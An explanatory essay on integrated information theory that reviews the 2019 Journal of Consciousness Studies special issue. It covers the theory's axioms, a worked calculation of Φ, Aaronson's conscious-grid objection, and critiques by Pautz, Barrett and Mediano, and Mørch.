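# The 2019 Journal of Consciousness Studies symposium on integrated information theory

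## What does integrated information theory claim, and what did the 2019 symposium contain?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a scientific theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, first proposed in 2004. Consciousness here means experience of any kind, from the sight of a crowded street to a vague fear in a dream. Tononi identifies consciousness with a kind of causal organisation. On his account, a physical system is conscious to the degree that it acts on itself as a whole, in ways that its parts taken separately do not. The theory's measure of this degree is a quantity called Φ (phi). In principle, someone who knew all the causal workings of a brain, an insect or a computer could calculate its Φ and learn whether it has experiences.

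In January 2019 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a special issue on IIT, with eight papers by philosophers and scientists. Much of their argument depends on the details of how Tononi reasons from experience to Φ.

### From experience to physical requirements

Most researchers start from the brain and ask which of its processes give rise to experience. Tononi goes the other way. He lists features that, he thinks, every conceivable experience has, and then asks what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. He calls the features axioms and the matching physical requirements postulates. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, give the current list of five:

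| Property | Axiom: every experience | Postulate: the physical system must |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for itself | have causes and effects within itself |
| Information | is specific, this one and no other | select one particular cause and effect by being in its present state |
| Integration | is a single whole | do so as a whole, in a way that does not reduce to separate subsets |
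| Exclusion | is definite, with all it contains and no more | do so as one definite set of units, no smaller and no larger |
| Composition | has structure | contain subsets with causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

These five rest on two more basic claims, that experience exists and that to exist physically is to have causes and effects. Version 3.0 of the theory, which the 2019 papers discuss, has nearly the same list, but it counts existence as the first axiom and treats intrinsicality as part of it.

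Tononi and Boly illustrate integration with the sight of a bedroom. Someone looking at it sees the left and right sides together, and nobody can conceive of that experience as one person seeing the left while another sees the right. They illustrate exclusion with the limits of the visual field, which includes both sides of the room but does not extend to the back of the head.

An axiom does not entail its postulate. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* notes, an epiphenomenalist, who thinks that experiences have causes but no effects, can accept that experience exists and still deny that whatever exists makes a difference to something. Tononi answers that the postulates are the best explanation of the axioms, which leaves them open to dispute in a way that the axioms are supposed not to be. Some axioms are open to dispute as well. *Integrated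 information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026), which is broadly sympathetic to the theory, treats exclusion as a reasonable assumption but not as something introspection makes obvious. This matters because exclusion is what allows only one of many overlapping systems to be conscious.

Applying the postulates to a brain roughly means calculating the integrated information of every set of neurons, large or small. Under the theory, a set with more integrated information than every set it overlaps with has maximal Φ and is conscious. The overlapping sets, such as half of it or the same set plus a few neurons, are not conscious. The value of Φ gives the amount of consciousness. What the experience is like depends on the set's cause-effect structure, which consists of everything each subset specifies about the system's past and future and how those specifications overlap. Tononi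 claims that this structure fully accounts for every feature of the experience, including colours and sounds.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, by Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), uses a separate quantity called system integrated information to identify the conscious system. Φ is then the sum of the integrated information across that system's cause-effect structure.

### A worked example with two units

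The version 3.0 calculation comes from Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. A simplified case that includes only causes, that is, what a system's present state reveals about its past, illustrates the idea.

In a simple example, two units, A and B, are each either on (1) or off (0), and each copies the other at every time step. If A is now on and B is off, a state written (1,0), the previous state must have been (0,1), because each unit has just copied the other. The calculation begins by treating all four possible past states as equally likely. The present state then rules out three of them.

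To find out how much of this information belongs to the whole system, we replace the connection from B to A with random noise and see what is lost. We can then infer nothing about B's past state from A's present state, but we can still infer from B's present state that A was off. The system's past state was therefore either (0,0) or (0,1), each with probability one half.

The last step measures how far apart the two probability distributions are, the one before the damage and the one after. Version 3.0 uses the earth mover's distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of earth and asks how much earth has to travel how far to turn one pile into the other. The distance between two states is the number of units that would have to flip. Half of the probability stays at (0,1) and half moves to (0,0), one flip away:

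$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1=0.5$$

Cutting the other connection also gives 0.5. The theory measures integration by the cut that does the least damage, on the reasoning that a system is only as integrated as its weakest link, so this pair's integration is 0.5.

Removing the connection from B to A permanently leaves a one-way chain in which B copies A and A receives nothing from B. Cutting the influence of A on B would still do damage, but the theory uses the least damaging cut. Here, that cut replaces the influence of B on A with noise. Since there was no such influence, nothing changes, and the distance is 0. The same is true of any feed-forward network, meaning one whose signals run one way only, because it can always be divided into two parts with no signals running from the second back to the first. Cutting in that direction changes nothing. A feed-forward network therefore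 has a Φ of zero, however large it is and whatever it can do. The unfolding argument, an objection published separately in 2019, starts from this result.

The one-way chain scores 0 only because the connections are cut in one direction at a time. In *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined for general physical systems*, a paper in the special issue, Barrett and Mediano (2019) give a condensed formula that separates the parts in both directions at once. With that formula, the copying pair would score 1 and the one-way chain 0.5.

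The full measure is much more elaborate. It repeats the calculation for effects and keeps the smaller result, goes through every subset of units, and compares whole cause-effect structures before and after each cut. It then repeats all of this for every graining, meaning every choice of units, time step and unit states that could describe the system, and takes the graining with the highest value. The computing time for even one graining grows faster than exponentially with the number of units. Barrett and Mediano noted in 2019 that researchers had computed Φ only for toy systems with a handful of components, and in 2026 Barrett and colleagues still had no value to report for any real physical system.

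Experimenters have instead used stand-ins for Φ, the best known of which is the perturbational complexity index. A magnetic pulse stimulates a small patch of the brain, and electrodes on the scalp record how varied the response is. In people who are awake, the response spreads and differs from place to place, while in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays local and looks much the same everywhere. Clinicians have used the index to assess brain-injured patients who cannot respond. Barrett and colleagues count these findings as real support for a link between consciousness and some mixture of information and integration. They add that the findings fit weaker versions of IIT equally well, and arguably rival theories too, so the findings do little to test Φ itself.

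### The conscious grid

If Φ depends on the weakest cut, a system can score highly just by having no weak cut, even if it is nothing like a brain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson built an objection on this point in May 2014, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He considered circuits that do one fixed, routine job, such as decoding a standard error-correcting code. If the logic gates are wired as an expander graph, a network in which many connections cross any dividing line, Φ keeps rising as the circuit grows. The theory therefore implies that a big enough circuit would be far more conscious than any human being, which Aaronson took to refute it.

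Tononi sent a 14-page reply, which Aaronson made public and answered in *Giulio Tononi and Me* on 30 May 2014. Tononi accepted the result and wrote that the expander was unnecessary, because even a flat square grid of XOR gates is conscious. (An XOR gate gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.) Aaronson estimated that a square grid of *n* gates has a Φ of about √*n*, roughly the number of connections that a cut through the middle severs. A million gates would then have a Φ of about 1,000, and Φ would keep growing without limit as gates were added. The same gates arranged in a line have only a tiny Φ, however many there are, because cutting the line at one point splits it in two.

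Tononi's first reason for accepting this was that common sense has a poor record, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson replied that clear cases give a word its meaning. If a new thermometer shows boiling water to be colder than ice, the thermometer is wrong. Aaronson was more certain that a toaster is not conscious than of any of the postulates. He also could not see how the postulates led to Φ, since a formula fixed by them should not have changed from version to version. The thermometer comparison is good but limited, because anyone can check that boiling water is hot by putting a hand near it, while nobody has ever checked a toaster for experience. Tononi can say that each of us knows exactly one clear case from the inside, which is where the axioms come from.

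Tononi's appeal to evidence is harder to defend. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 69 billion neurons against some 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, yet losing it hardly affects consciousness. Tononi's explanation was that the cerebellum integrates little because its modules have few connections with one another. Aaronson asked how Tononi knew that the cerebellum had no separate consciousness of its own. If it is fair to assume that it has none, it seems fair to assume the same of a grid of gates. The cerebellum therefore cannot count as a success for the theory unless the grid can count as a failure. This objection looks right. Patients without a cerebellum can report that their experience is much as before, which is good evidence about where their own consciousness is located. But it is not evidence about experiences that no one can report, and the grid's would be of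 that kind. Tononi's verdict on the grid therefore has to rest on the axioms and postulates alone.

Tononi's remaining argument was about the experience of staring at a blank wall. The experience contains many locations, each to the left or right of others, nearer or further away, even though it seems empty. He argued that something physical has to account for these relations, and that a grid of connected units has the right causal structure to do it. Aaronson answered that a rope also looks like an ordered row of points, yet IIT assigns almost no consciousness to a row of gates.

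The grid has since become part of the case for the theory. Andrew Haun and Tononi worked the idea out in 2019, as Barrett and colleagues describe. In a grid, only connected patches of units contribute to the cause-effect structure, and those patches overlap in the same pattern as the spots that a person can pick out in the visual field. Barrett and colleagues count this among the theory's notable achievements and say that no other major theory of consciousness has an account of why space feels extended. An explanation of why human vision feels spatial could be correct even if not every grid of gates experiences space. Aaronson remained unconvinced. In July 2019 he gave a talk, *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (Aaronson, 2019), whose subtitle referred to lessons from the theory's failure.

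### The special issue

By 2019, then, critics could not embarrass the theory's defenders just by pointing out that it counts some strange objects as conscious, and most of the papers in the special issue focus on other points. The contents list from the journal's publisher, Imprint Academic, shows a four-page introduction by the editor, the philosopher Garrett Mindt, followed by eight papers on IIT, two papers on other theories and some book reviews. Neither Tononi nor Christof Koch, the neuroscientist who has done most to promote the theory, wrote a paper or a reply for the issue.

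Four of the papers are mainly critical. Barrett and Mediano argue that Φ has no definite value for most physical systems. Adam Pautz asks what the theory's central claims mean. Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that the exclusion postulate makes a system's consciousness depend on what surrounds it. Carlos Montemayor, J. Acacio de Barros and Leonardo De Assis doubt that the theory has a satisfactory notion of information. Two others try to repair the theory. Kelvin McQueen tries to separate it from its founders' philosophical interpretation, and Matthew Owen, in *Exploring Common Ground between Integrated Information Theory and Aristotelian Metaphysics* (2019), draws on Aristotle to limit which things count as conscious. Matteo Grasso compares IIT with Russellian monism, the view that consciousness or something close to it underlies the structure that physics describes. Luis Favela places the theory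 within a wider family of sciences.

The division between critics and defenders was not firm. In *The Problem with the 'Information' in Integrated Information Theory*, Mindt (2017) had argued that IIT describes only structure and change over time, and so doesn't explain why any of it should feel like something. By 2021 Mindt held a fellowship in Tononi's department. In *Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal*, Mindt (2021) withdrew much of this objection, arguing that it applies to structure as an outside observer describes it but not to the structure a system has for itself. That year Grasso and Mindt co-authored *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, 2021) with Tononi.

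Favela's paper is the most favourable to the theory's method. Favela argues that IIT belongs with the complexity sciences, which study systems whose behaviour comes more from the interactions among their parts than from the parts themselves. A plumber can explain a toilet one component at a time, he says, but studying single locusts will not explain how a swarm moves. Grouping IIT with these sciences fits its history, since it grew out of Tononi's work with Gerald Edelman in the 1990s on the complexity of brain activity. Mindt thinks the kinship is superficial in some respects, because IIT tries to describe what a system is for itself, whereas complexity science describes it from outside, which leaves open whether even a very complex swarm feels anything.

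Montemayor, de Barros and De Assis set three conditions that any theory of information must meet: implementation, formalization and representation. They argue that IIT cannot meet the first two until its supporters clarify how integrated information relates to Shannon information, the standard engineering measure of how much a receiver learns from a message. The third condition concerns meaning, such as the fact that an experience of a dog is about a dog. They say IIT cannot capture this without models of concepts, of the roles concepts play in thought, and of how context changes them. They also think the difference between being conscious of something and attending to it is a complication. Still, they see enormous potential in the theory and end with recommendations for fixing it.

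Supporters of IIT would dispute the terms of the third condition. Tononi and Boly say that the meaning of an experience is the way it feels, whether or not anything outside matches it, and that a stimulus triggers a meaning that the brain's structure already supplies. If so, an experience of a dog can mean something without representing a dog. They also call integrated information, which is about meaning, "orthogonal" to Shannon's notion, which is about messages. This distinguishes the two notions but doesn't answer Montemayor and his co-authors' question about how they are related.

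## Does the theory say clearly what it measures?

IIT claims that a system's level of consciousness is its value of Φ. The claim has the same form as the discovery that heat is the motion of molecules. That discovery made sense because people already knew what hotter and colder meant, and physicists could specify which quantity of motion was involved. Pautz (2019), in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, takes Φ for granted and asks what a "level of consciousness" is. Barrett and Mediano ask whether Φ has a value at all for systems like brains.

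### The level of consciousness

Pautz objects that nobody can test IIT's claims without knowing what they mean. Suppose that a few drinks halve the Φ of someone's brain. IIT then implies that her level of consciousness has halved, and to check this we would need some idea, independent of Φ, of what half as much consciousness is. Without one, he says, the theory might as well be about the "bling-value" of consciousness. In *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* (2015), he had already asked what it could mean for a grid to have ten times as much consciousness as a person wide awake after a morning coffee. He does not argue that IIT is false, or think that conscious grids refute it. Some of our best physical theories also have strange consequences, and he thinks an elegant theory that fits the evidence from human beings might deserve belief in spite of them.

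Experiences vary in degree in several ways, and he lists five:

| Dimension | What varies | Example of low and high |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | how strong the contents are | a barely audible noise, a rock concert |
| Complexity | how much the experience contains | a minty smell, a street in Paris |
| Determinacy | how specific the contents are | a tomato at the edge of sight, a tomato straight ahead |
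| Access | how much of the content reaches thought and action | an inattentive person, a fully attentive one |
| Richness of repertoire | how many different experiences the creature can have | a newborn, an adult |

Φ has a ratio scale, so one value can be twice another, as with weights but not with places in a race. It also has no upper limit, since the Φ of a grid keeps growing as the grid grows. If Φ measures the level of consciousness, that level must also have a ratio scale and no upper limit.

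Pautz rules out intensity and complexity because Tononi holds that a person staring at a blank wall can be highly conscious, and such an experience is neither intense nor complex. Determinacy and access look more promising because both plausibly drop when people are drowsy or drunk, as Tononi and Koch write that the level of consciousness does. But both have an upper limit, since someone who sees a perfectly specific shade of white cannot see it more specifically, and someone who has taken in everything in her experience cannot take in more of it. Access also fails for the grid, which has no thoughts or actions for the contents of its experience to reach.

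The richness of the repertoire has no obvious ceiling, and in 2008 Tononi came close to equating it with level of consciousness. He wrote that seeing a plain lit screen involves a high level of consciousness because the viewer distinguishes it from countless other things she might have seen. In reply, Pautz imagines someone looking at a white screen who, without knowing it, suddenly loses the ability to smell. Her repertoire has shrunk, so on this reading her level of consciousness has fallen, although her experience has not changed. The reading also conflicts with Tononi and Koch's claim that drowsy people have a lower level of consciousness than alert people, since drowsy people can presumably still have all the same experiences.

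The weakest step is the one that rules out complexity. A blank wall seems simple to Pautz, but Tononi and Boly hold that every experience, even one of darkness and silence, has an immensely rich structure. In version 4.0, Φ is a sum with a term for each distinction (a cause and effect that some subset of units specifies) and each relation (an overlap among distinctions). A supporter could therefore say that the level of consciousness is the amount of structure in an experience, which has a natural zero and no upper limit. But the numbers are then hard to believe. Tononi and Boly put the maximum number of relations among *n* units at 2^(2^*n* − 1) − 1, which is about 10^308 for ten units and 10^616 for eleven. Actual systems may stay far below the maximum. Still, if the amount of consciousness grew at anything like that rate, losing a small group of neurons could divide it by an enormous factor,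 and people lose neurons all the time without noticing any such change.

Pautz says only that his list seems to exhaust the options, and he considers one way it might not. A creature that had only ever seen a single shade of red would not know that experiences can vary in colour, and perhaps we are similarly stuck at one level of consciousness. He answers that Tononi and Koch describe our own level as rising and falling, so we should know the dimension from our own case. That seems right. Tononi and Boly now define the quantity of consciousness as "the degree of intrinsic existence", which renames the quantity without explaining it. Everyone has some grip on consciousness fading as they fall asleep, but from this we can tell only that there is less of it than before, not how much less.

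A supporter might reply that the theory itself will supply the ratios, just as physics gave meaning to "twice as hot" long after people could rank things as hotter or colder. But physicists could tie their new scale to measurable effects, such as the expansion of gases, and so far nobody has been able to do this for Φ in a brain.

### Several measures in place of one

In 2026, Barrett and colleagues conceded the main point, that it is unclear what aspect of experience Φ captures. They suggest replacing the single level with several measures. One is the average of Φ over a period, which they offer as a precise sense of "intensity". Others are how much quantities in the cause-effect structure vary over that period and how complex the structure is.

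They use these measures to answer Aaronson's objection. A grid whose gates are all off can have an enormous Φ, but if nothing disturbs it, it stays off and the contents of its experience never change. Its structure also corresponds only to empty space, without objects or even a sense of time. Because the grid has a high average Φ but no variation and very little complexity, they conclude that its experience is minimal however large the grid is.

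This is only a partial answer. If even one gate in a grid of XOR gates starts on, its neighbours switch on in turn and the pattern keeps changing. An experience can also be unchanging without being slight, as a steady pain shows. Tononi and Boly themselves compare the experience of a largely inactive cortex to the states of "pure presence" that some long-term meditators report, which are vivid experiences of vast, often luminous space with no thoughts or objects in them. An exploratory study found reduced electrical activity in the brains of trained meditators during such states, as IIT would lead one to expect. If the comparison holds, an inactive grid's experience is vivid even though it contains no thoughts or objects.

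Barrett and colleagues also doubt that any set of measures drawn from the cause-effect structure could capture everything of interest, including the sense of self, awareness of one's own thinking and the capacity to suffer.

### From structure to particular experiences

Pautz's other questions are about what experiences are like. IIT's answer is the cause-effect structure, which he calls the "T-shape", after Tononi. The only general law he could find linking structures to experiences is that if structure A is more similar to B than to C, the experience matching A is also more similar to B's than to C's.

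He imagines a scientist who knows every physical fact about an unfamiliar creature called Karl. The scientist shows Karl three objects and works out that the first structure in his brain is more like the second than the third. From this she can infer that his first experience is more like his second than his third. But she cannot tell whether he is seeing reds or greens, or even whether he is seeing colours rather than smelling something. She also cannot infer ratios between his experiences. For human listeners, a sound that is 10 decibels more intense seems roughly twice as loud. If this is also true of Karl, she could not infer it from any ordering of similarities.

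Balduzzi and Tononi suggested in 2009 that each sense has its own family of shapes, so that colours might be pyramids pointing in different directions. That could separate colours from smells, but not reds from greens. A separate law for every shape and every shade would do so, but the list of laws would be endless, whereas Newton needed only one law of gravity. Pautz asks for a few general laws from which the particular cases follow.

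He also asks about binding. If Karl hallucinates a blue sphere above a green triangle, a separate structure in his brain for each colour and each shape would not explain why the blue goes with the sphere. Version 4.0 of the theory provides the beginning of an answer. Albantakis and colleagues made relations, the overlaps among distinctions, an explicit part of the structure, and these overlaps might tie a colour to a shape. Tononi's group is still working on how this would explain the experience of an object.

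Pautz thinks that ordinary neuroscience has done better. Odours that people rate as alike produce similar patterns of activity in the smell cortex, and perceived loudness correlates with how often neurons in the auditory nerve fire and how widely the firing spreads. He knows of no evidence that favours T-shapes over explanations like these. The comparison is a little generous to neuroscience, because the human correlations come from people who could say what they smelled and heard, and we couldn't use them to work out what Karl experiences unless his brain were built like ours. It is still fair to put the question to IIT's supporters, because they claim that the structure accounts for every property of an experience with nothing added.

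Pautz considers one prediction of the T-shape theory already false. The structure depends on the whole conscious system, so a change in one sense should affect the others. Taken literally, this means that if someone loses all capacity for smell, everything she sees should look at least slightly different, and he says it does not. But his examples include both infections and strokes, which IIT treats differently. An infection that destroys receptors in the nose leaves the brain's wiring alone, and under IIT neurons that are silent but able to fire still contribute to experience, so little or nothing need change. A stroke that destroyed smell cortex would be a better test, if that cortex belongs to the conscious system, although a patient could easily miss a slight change in how everything looks. A supporter of IIT can give the same reply about the white screen.

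Some evidence suggests that wiring affects experience independently of activity. In an experiment that Tononi and Boly describe, researchers repeatedly flashed two nearby spots together to strengthen the connections between the neurons responding to them. People then saw the space between two other spots as contracted. The experimenters had to presume that the activity caused by those other spots had not changed, and the result concerns only vision, so it gives little support to the idea that losing smell changes sight.

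The best reply to the question about Karl comes from work on space and time, which relies on more than similarity. In their account of visual space, Haun and Tononi describe relations that hold both among a grid's patches and among spots in the visual field: every spot overlaps itself, some contain others, some partly overlap, and overlapping spots join into larger ones. In 2024 Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi gave a similar account of the feeling that time flows, based on grids with directed connections. (Such a grid would need loops, since a purely feed-forward network has a Φ of zero.) With these accounts, the scientist could say that Karl experiences something extended or something flowing without comparing it to any other experience.

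Extension and flow are the easiest cases for a theory of structure, because they seem to consist of relations. Red is not obviously made up of relations, and Tononi and Boly list colours and sounds as work in progress. The doubling of loudness also remains unexplained. McQueen suggested to Pautz that a T-shape might have an "extent" that doubles when loudness does, but Pautz was not sure what the extent of a T-shape would be.

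### Does Φ have a value?

If Φ is a basic physical quantity like mass or charge, as IIT implies, every system must have a single value of it, even if that value would take too long to calculate. Barrett and Mediano find three ways in which IIT 3.0 fails to provide one.

The theory's axioms don't specify how to measure the distance between two states, and the choice can alter Φ. Counting the units that differ works only when every unit is either on or off. If two units can each take many values, and one rises by 3 while the other rises by 4, the two states are 7 apart if we add the changes, 5 apart in a straight line, and 4 apart if we count only the larger change. Mathematicians use all three distances. The earth mover's distance is also only one of several ways to compare probability distributions.

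A second problem is that the calculation begins by treating all possible states as equally likely, which is impossible for a quantity that varies continuously and has no fixed limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. If every equal stretch of an endless range has the same probability, the probabilities add up to either zero or infinity, when they have to add up to 1. Dividing the range into a finite number of steps avoids this, but then someone has to choose the steps, and nobody has shown that Φ stays finite as they get smaller.

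The last problem is memory. The formula needs the probability of the next state given the present state alone, but in a system with memory, that probability also depends on earlier states. Brains have memory of this kind at many levels, from the currents through single membrane channels to the electrical activity recorded at the scalp.

A system may have memory under some grainings and none under others. One might hope to use only the convenient grainings, but IIT assigns to each system the highest Φ that any graining gives, and nobody can find the highest number on a list if one of the entries has no value. Barrett and Mediano illustrate this with a random walk. A number goes up or down by one at each time step, with equal chances, and has no upper or lower limit. Described by its exact value, it has no memory. A coarser description calls it "on" when it is above some threshold and "off"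 otherwise. To calculate Φ for this graining, we need the chance that it stays on for another step. If it is just one above the threshold, the chance is one half, and if it is any higher, it is certain to stay on. We therefore need to know how likely it is to be at each value above the threshold, and no even spread of probability over an endless range exists. If we arbitrarily allow only the first *N* values above the threshold, and treat them as equally likely, the chance is

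$$1-\frac{1}{2N}$$

This is 0.5 when *N* is 1 and 0.95 when *N* is 10. It approaches 1 as *N* grows without limit, which would mean that the walk never drops below the threshold again. But an endless random walk is certain to do so eventually. Looking further back in time does not help, because the range of possible values only widens.

### Attempts at repair

Tononi's group agrees that the theory needs a unique measure. The quantity and quality of consciousness "cannot vary with the measure chosen", according to their 2021 paper *Mechanism Integrated Information*. The measure in version 4.0 comes from Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2020), in *A measure for intrinsic information*. They call it the intrinsic difference:

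$$D(P,Q)=\max_{\alpha}\; p_\alpha \log_2\frac{p_\alpha}{q_\alpha}$$

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities of the same state α in the two distributions, and the measure uses the state that gives the largest result. In the copying pair from the worked example, cutting a connection lowered the probability of the past state (0,1) from 1 to one half, so the intrinsic difference is 1 × log₂ 2 = 1. The formula does not depend on the distance between states, which removes the first problem as Barrett and Mediano stated it.

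Barbosa and colleagues proved that only this formula and its multiples have three properties they require. The measure must be zero only when the two distributions are the same, it must reflect a single state instead of an average, and noise must dilute it. They illustrate dilution with a person in a sealed room who receives symbols over eight wires, one of which works perfectly while the other seven carry only noise. The standard measure gives one bit of information, because an engineer could recover the signal from the good wire. The intrinsic difference is only 1/128, because the person inside sees the right symbol once in 128 times and cannot separate the wires. The proof is sound, but it gives no reason to accept the formula to anyone who doubts one of the required properties, such as that information should depend on a single best state.

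The formula for integrated information has since changed again. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2026) keeps the intrinsic difference but gives a score of zero to any system whose present state makes its next state certain. The copying pair now scores zero, as does a grid of perfectly reliable logic gates, at least when described gate by gate. A single unit that tends to stay as it is scores highest if it does so about 74% of the time. Aaronson's grids remain a problem for the theory, because real gates sometimes fail and in a large grid the small chances of failure add up. The change also strengthens Aaronson's complaint that a formula fixed by the postulates should not keep changing.

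Tononi and Boly assume that the world consists of a finite number of smallest units that change in discrete steps. Under that assumption no quantity has an endless range, so Barrett and Mediano's random walk cannot occur. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for calculating integrated information when the units are larger, and Mayner and colleagues explain that the probabilities for larger units come from those for the smallest ones. If the smallest units have no memory, coarse grainings that do have memory seem to pose no problem of definition. But all this depends on physics turning out a certain way, and as Barrett and colleagues point out, the most successful fundamental theories describe continuous fields. They would prefer to rebuild IIT around the electromagnetic field and to calculate from the system's present state alone, without its past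 or future.

Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, tried to extend IIT 3.0 to continuous systems and systems with memory. They follow a system's whole course over time instead of a single step, and where a range is infinite they average over a large finite region of it. Choosing that region reintroduces some arbitrariness, and they do not regard their definitions as satisfactory for IIT in general. Barrett and colleagues add that the calculation has to predict one part of a system while assuming nothing about the present state of another. Treating all present states of that other part as equally likely leaves its past unspecified, which matters if the system has memory.

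To address the problem of distance, Kleiner and Tull propose that the distances in the theory should match how similar experiences feel to each other. This would make the choice of distances less arbitrary, but supporters could no longer count that match, the one law that Pautz found, as a prediction of the theory.

### Φ and its proxies

Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ still has no defined value for a brain, because brain activity has memory under the grainings that scientists typically use to model it. They object to researchers' claims to have approximated Φ from brain recordings, because an approximation needs a definite target and a known limit on the error. Newton's theory approximates the path that Einstein's theory gives for a rocket, and physicists can say how far apart the two answers will be. Gross domestic product, by contrast, is a useful proxy for a country's standard of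 living, but no formula connects the two.

The perturbational complexity index is a proxy for Φ, and Tononi and Boly call it "crude". Such measures reflect at most two of the properties in IIT's axioms, information and integration. Researchers have found some connection between the index and an earlier version of Φ in small networks of logic gates. But proxies for Φ often give conflicting results, and changing one setting in a model can raise some and lower others.

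## Does the theory spread consciousness everywhere and make it depend on a system's surroundings?

If someone repaired Φ so that every physical system had a value, IIT would apply to far more than brains. Even atoms have some Φ, so an atom that is not part of a larger system with more Φ would have a tiny amount of consciousness. This is close to panpsychism, the view that consciousness is fundamental and present nearly everywhere in nature. The exclusion postulate limits this spread by allowing only one of several overlapping systems to be conscious, but it also seems to make a system's consciousness depend on its surroundings.

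### Atoms but not tables

In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) agree with panpsychists that consciousness is a fundamental property, that it comes in degrees and that some very simple systems may have a little of it. But they argue that some things are not conscious, including heaps of sand, groups of people and feed-forward networks. A heap has no experience even if the molecules in it do. Exclusion also applies inside a conscious brain, where a neuron contributes to the person's experience but has none of its own.

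Tononi and Boly now describe this as a difference in how things exist. An apple, a table or a planet is probably an "extrinsic entity", which exists for whoever observes it but not for itself. They also expect the brain to contain many tiny complexes outside the main one, but say that this "ontological dust" would not be conscious in any meaningful way.

Mørch (2019) also notes in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* that a simple particle on its own, such as an electron, may have no Φ. IIT therefore implies something very close to panpsychism, but perhaps not full panpsychism.

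### The tallest person in the room

Mørch's main argument is about exclusion. A property is intrinsic if it does not constitutively depend on anything outside the thing that has it. Height is intrinsic, but being the tallest person in the room is not, because someone taller can walk in. Consciousness seems to be intrinsic, like height. Removing the oxygen from a room makes the people in it lose consciousness, but only by affecting their brains. If their brains somehow stayed exactly as they were, they would stay conscious.

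Having maximal Φ is an extrinsic property, like being the tallest, because it depends on whether any overlapping system has more Φ. IIT says consciousness is identical to maximal Φ, but if consciousness is intrinsic, it cannot be identical to an extrinsic property. The philosopher David Chalmers had mentioned this problem in a footnote in 2016, but nobody had examined it in detail.

One of Mørch's cases is the split brain, in which damage to the fibres between the two hemispheres seems to leave a patient with two streams of consciousness. McQueen (2019), in *Illusionist Integrated Information Theory*, gives a toy model of IIT's explanation. It uses the formula from version 2.0, which takes the information that a whole system has about its next state and subtracts what its parts have about theirs. In the copying pair from the worked example, the present state narrows four possible next states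 to one, which amounts to two bits. Neither unit alone reveals anything about its own next state, so the pair's Φ is 2. Two such pairs with no connections between them represent the separated hemispheres. Together they have four bits, but the pairs already account for all four:

$$\Phi=4-(2+2)=0$$

Each hemisphere is therefore conscious and the whole brain is not. When the connections are intact, the whole brain has more Φ than either hemisphere and is the only conscious system.

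If the connections between the hemispheres healed, then under IIT each hemisphere would lose its separate consciousness, even though nothing inside it need have changed, since the healed fibres lie outside both. Philosophers dispute whether split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness, but Mørch's argument depends only on IIT's account of them.

In the other case, ten brains wired together in a grid have much less Φ as a group than any one of them has alone. But the Φ of a grid can keep rising as it grows, until, perhaps with the trillionth brain, the grid has more Φ than any of its members. Connecting that last brain instantly ends the separate consciousness of all the others, including those so far away that the new one has no causal effect on them. Tononi replied to Mørch that noise in the connections would stop the grid's Φ from rising beyond a certain point. She answers that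 a grid without noise still seems possible in principle, and that even a noisy grid could have more Φ than its members if they had less Φ than a brain.

The comparison with height understates this change, because the brains in the grid lose all experience, while someone who stops being the tallest person in the room loses nothing they could feel.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Mørch argues that nearly every theory of consciousness faces the same difficulty, because three attractive claims are inconsistent:

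- **Intrinsicality:** consciousness is an intrinsic property.
- **Non-overlap:** conscious systems do not overlap with other conscious systems.
- **Reductionism:** more fundamental properties constitute consciousness.

The conflict arises, for example, in global workspace theory, one of IIT's main rivals, which holds that a brain is conscious because its structure makes information available to many processes at once. If one neuron were left out, the rest would almost certainly still be a global workspace. If being a workspace is enough for consciousness, that slightly smaller workspace is conscious too, and so are a vast number of others that overlap with it. Supporters could say that only the largest workspace counts, but whether a workspace is the largest depends on what else is attached to it, so consciousness would no longer be intrinsic.

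A theory could avoid making consciousness depend on a system's surroundings by tying it to workspaces of one exact size, but brains differ too much for that to be plausible. It could instead count only the smallest workspace as conscious, since whether a workspace contains a smaller one depends only on its own parts. Mørch objects that a child's consciousness grows as the brain grows, whereas the smallest workspace would typically stay the same size while larger ones formed around it.

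Replacing IIT with another theory therefore does not remove the problem, and Mørch thinks IIT's supporters could quite defensibly give up intrinsicality. She suspects that dependence on distant things seems absurd partly because people confuse it with causation at a distance. Someone at the far end of a large hall can affect who is the tallest person in it, and nobody finds that mysterious. Even so, exclusion might not prevent all overlap, because two overlapping systems could have exactly the same Φ. A supporter could add a rule that neither system is conscious in that case, but the rule would be arbitrary.

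### Why dropping exclusion is not enough

Supporters of IIT could instead drop exclusion and let conscious systems overlap. Many parts of each brain would then have experiences, as would social groups and perhaps the solar system. IIT would also lose its simplest explanation of dreamless sleep. A sleeping brain still has some Φ, but with exclusion, supporters can say that the whole brain is unconscious because its parts have more Φ than it does. Without exclusion, they would have to say that the sleeper is dimly conscious and unable to remember it.

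Even this would not make consciousness intrinsic, because Φ itself depends on background conditions. The calculation holds everything outside the system fixed in its actual state, and a different outside state can give a different Φ. Suppose the copying pair is changed so that B copies A only when an outside unit, E, is on, and when E is off, B goes off whatever A does. A and B were both off a moment ago and are both off now, as they would be whether E was on or off. Their Φ still depends on E. If E was on, the simplified calculation gives the pair a Φ of 0.5, as before. If E was off, A had no influence on B, so the pair amounts to a one-way chain and its Φ is 0.

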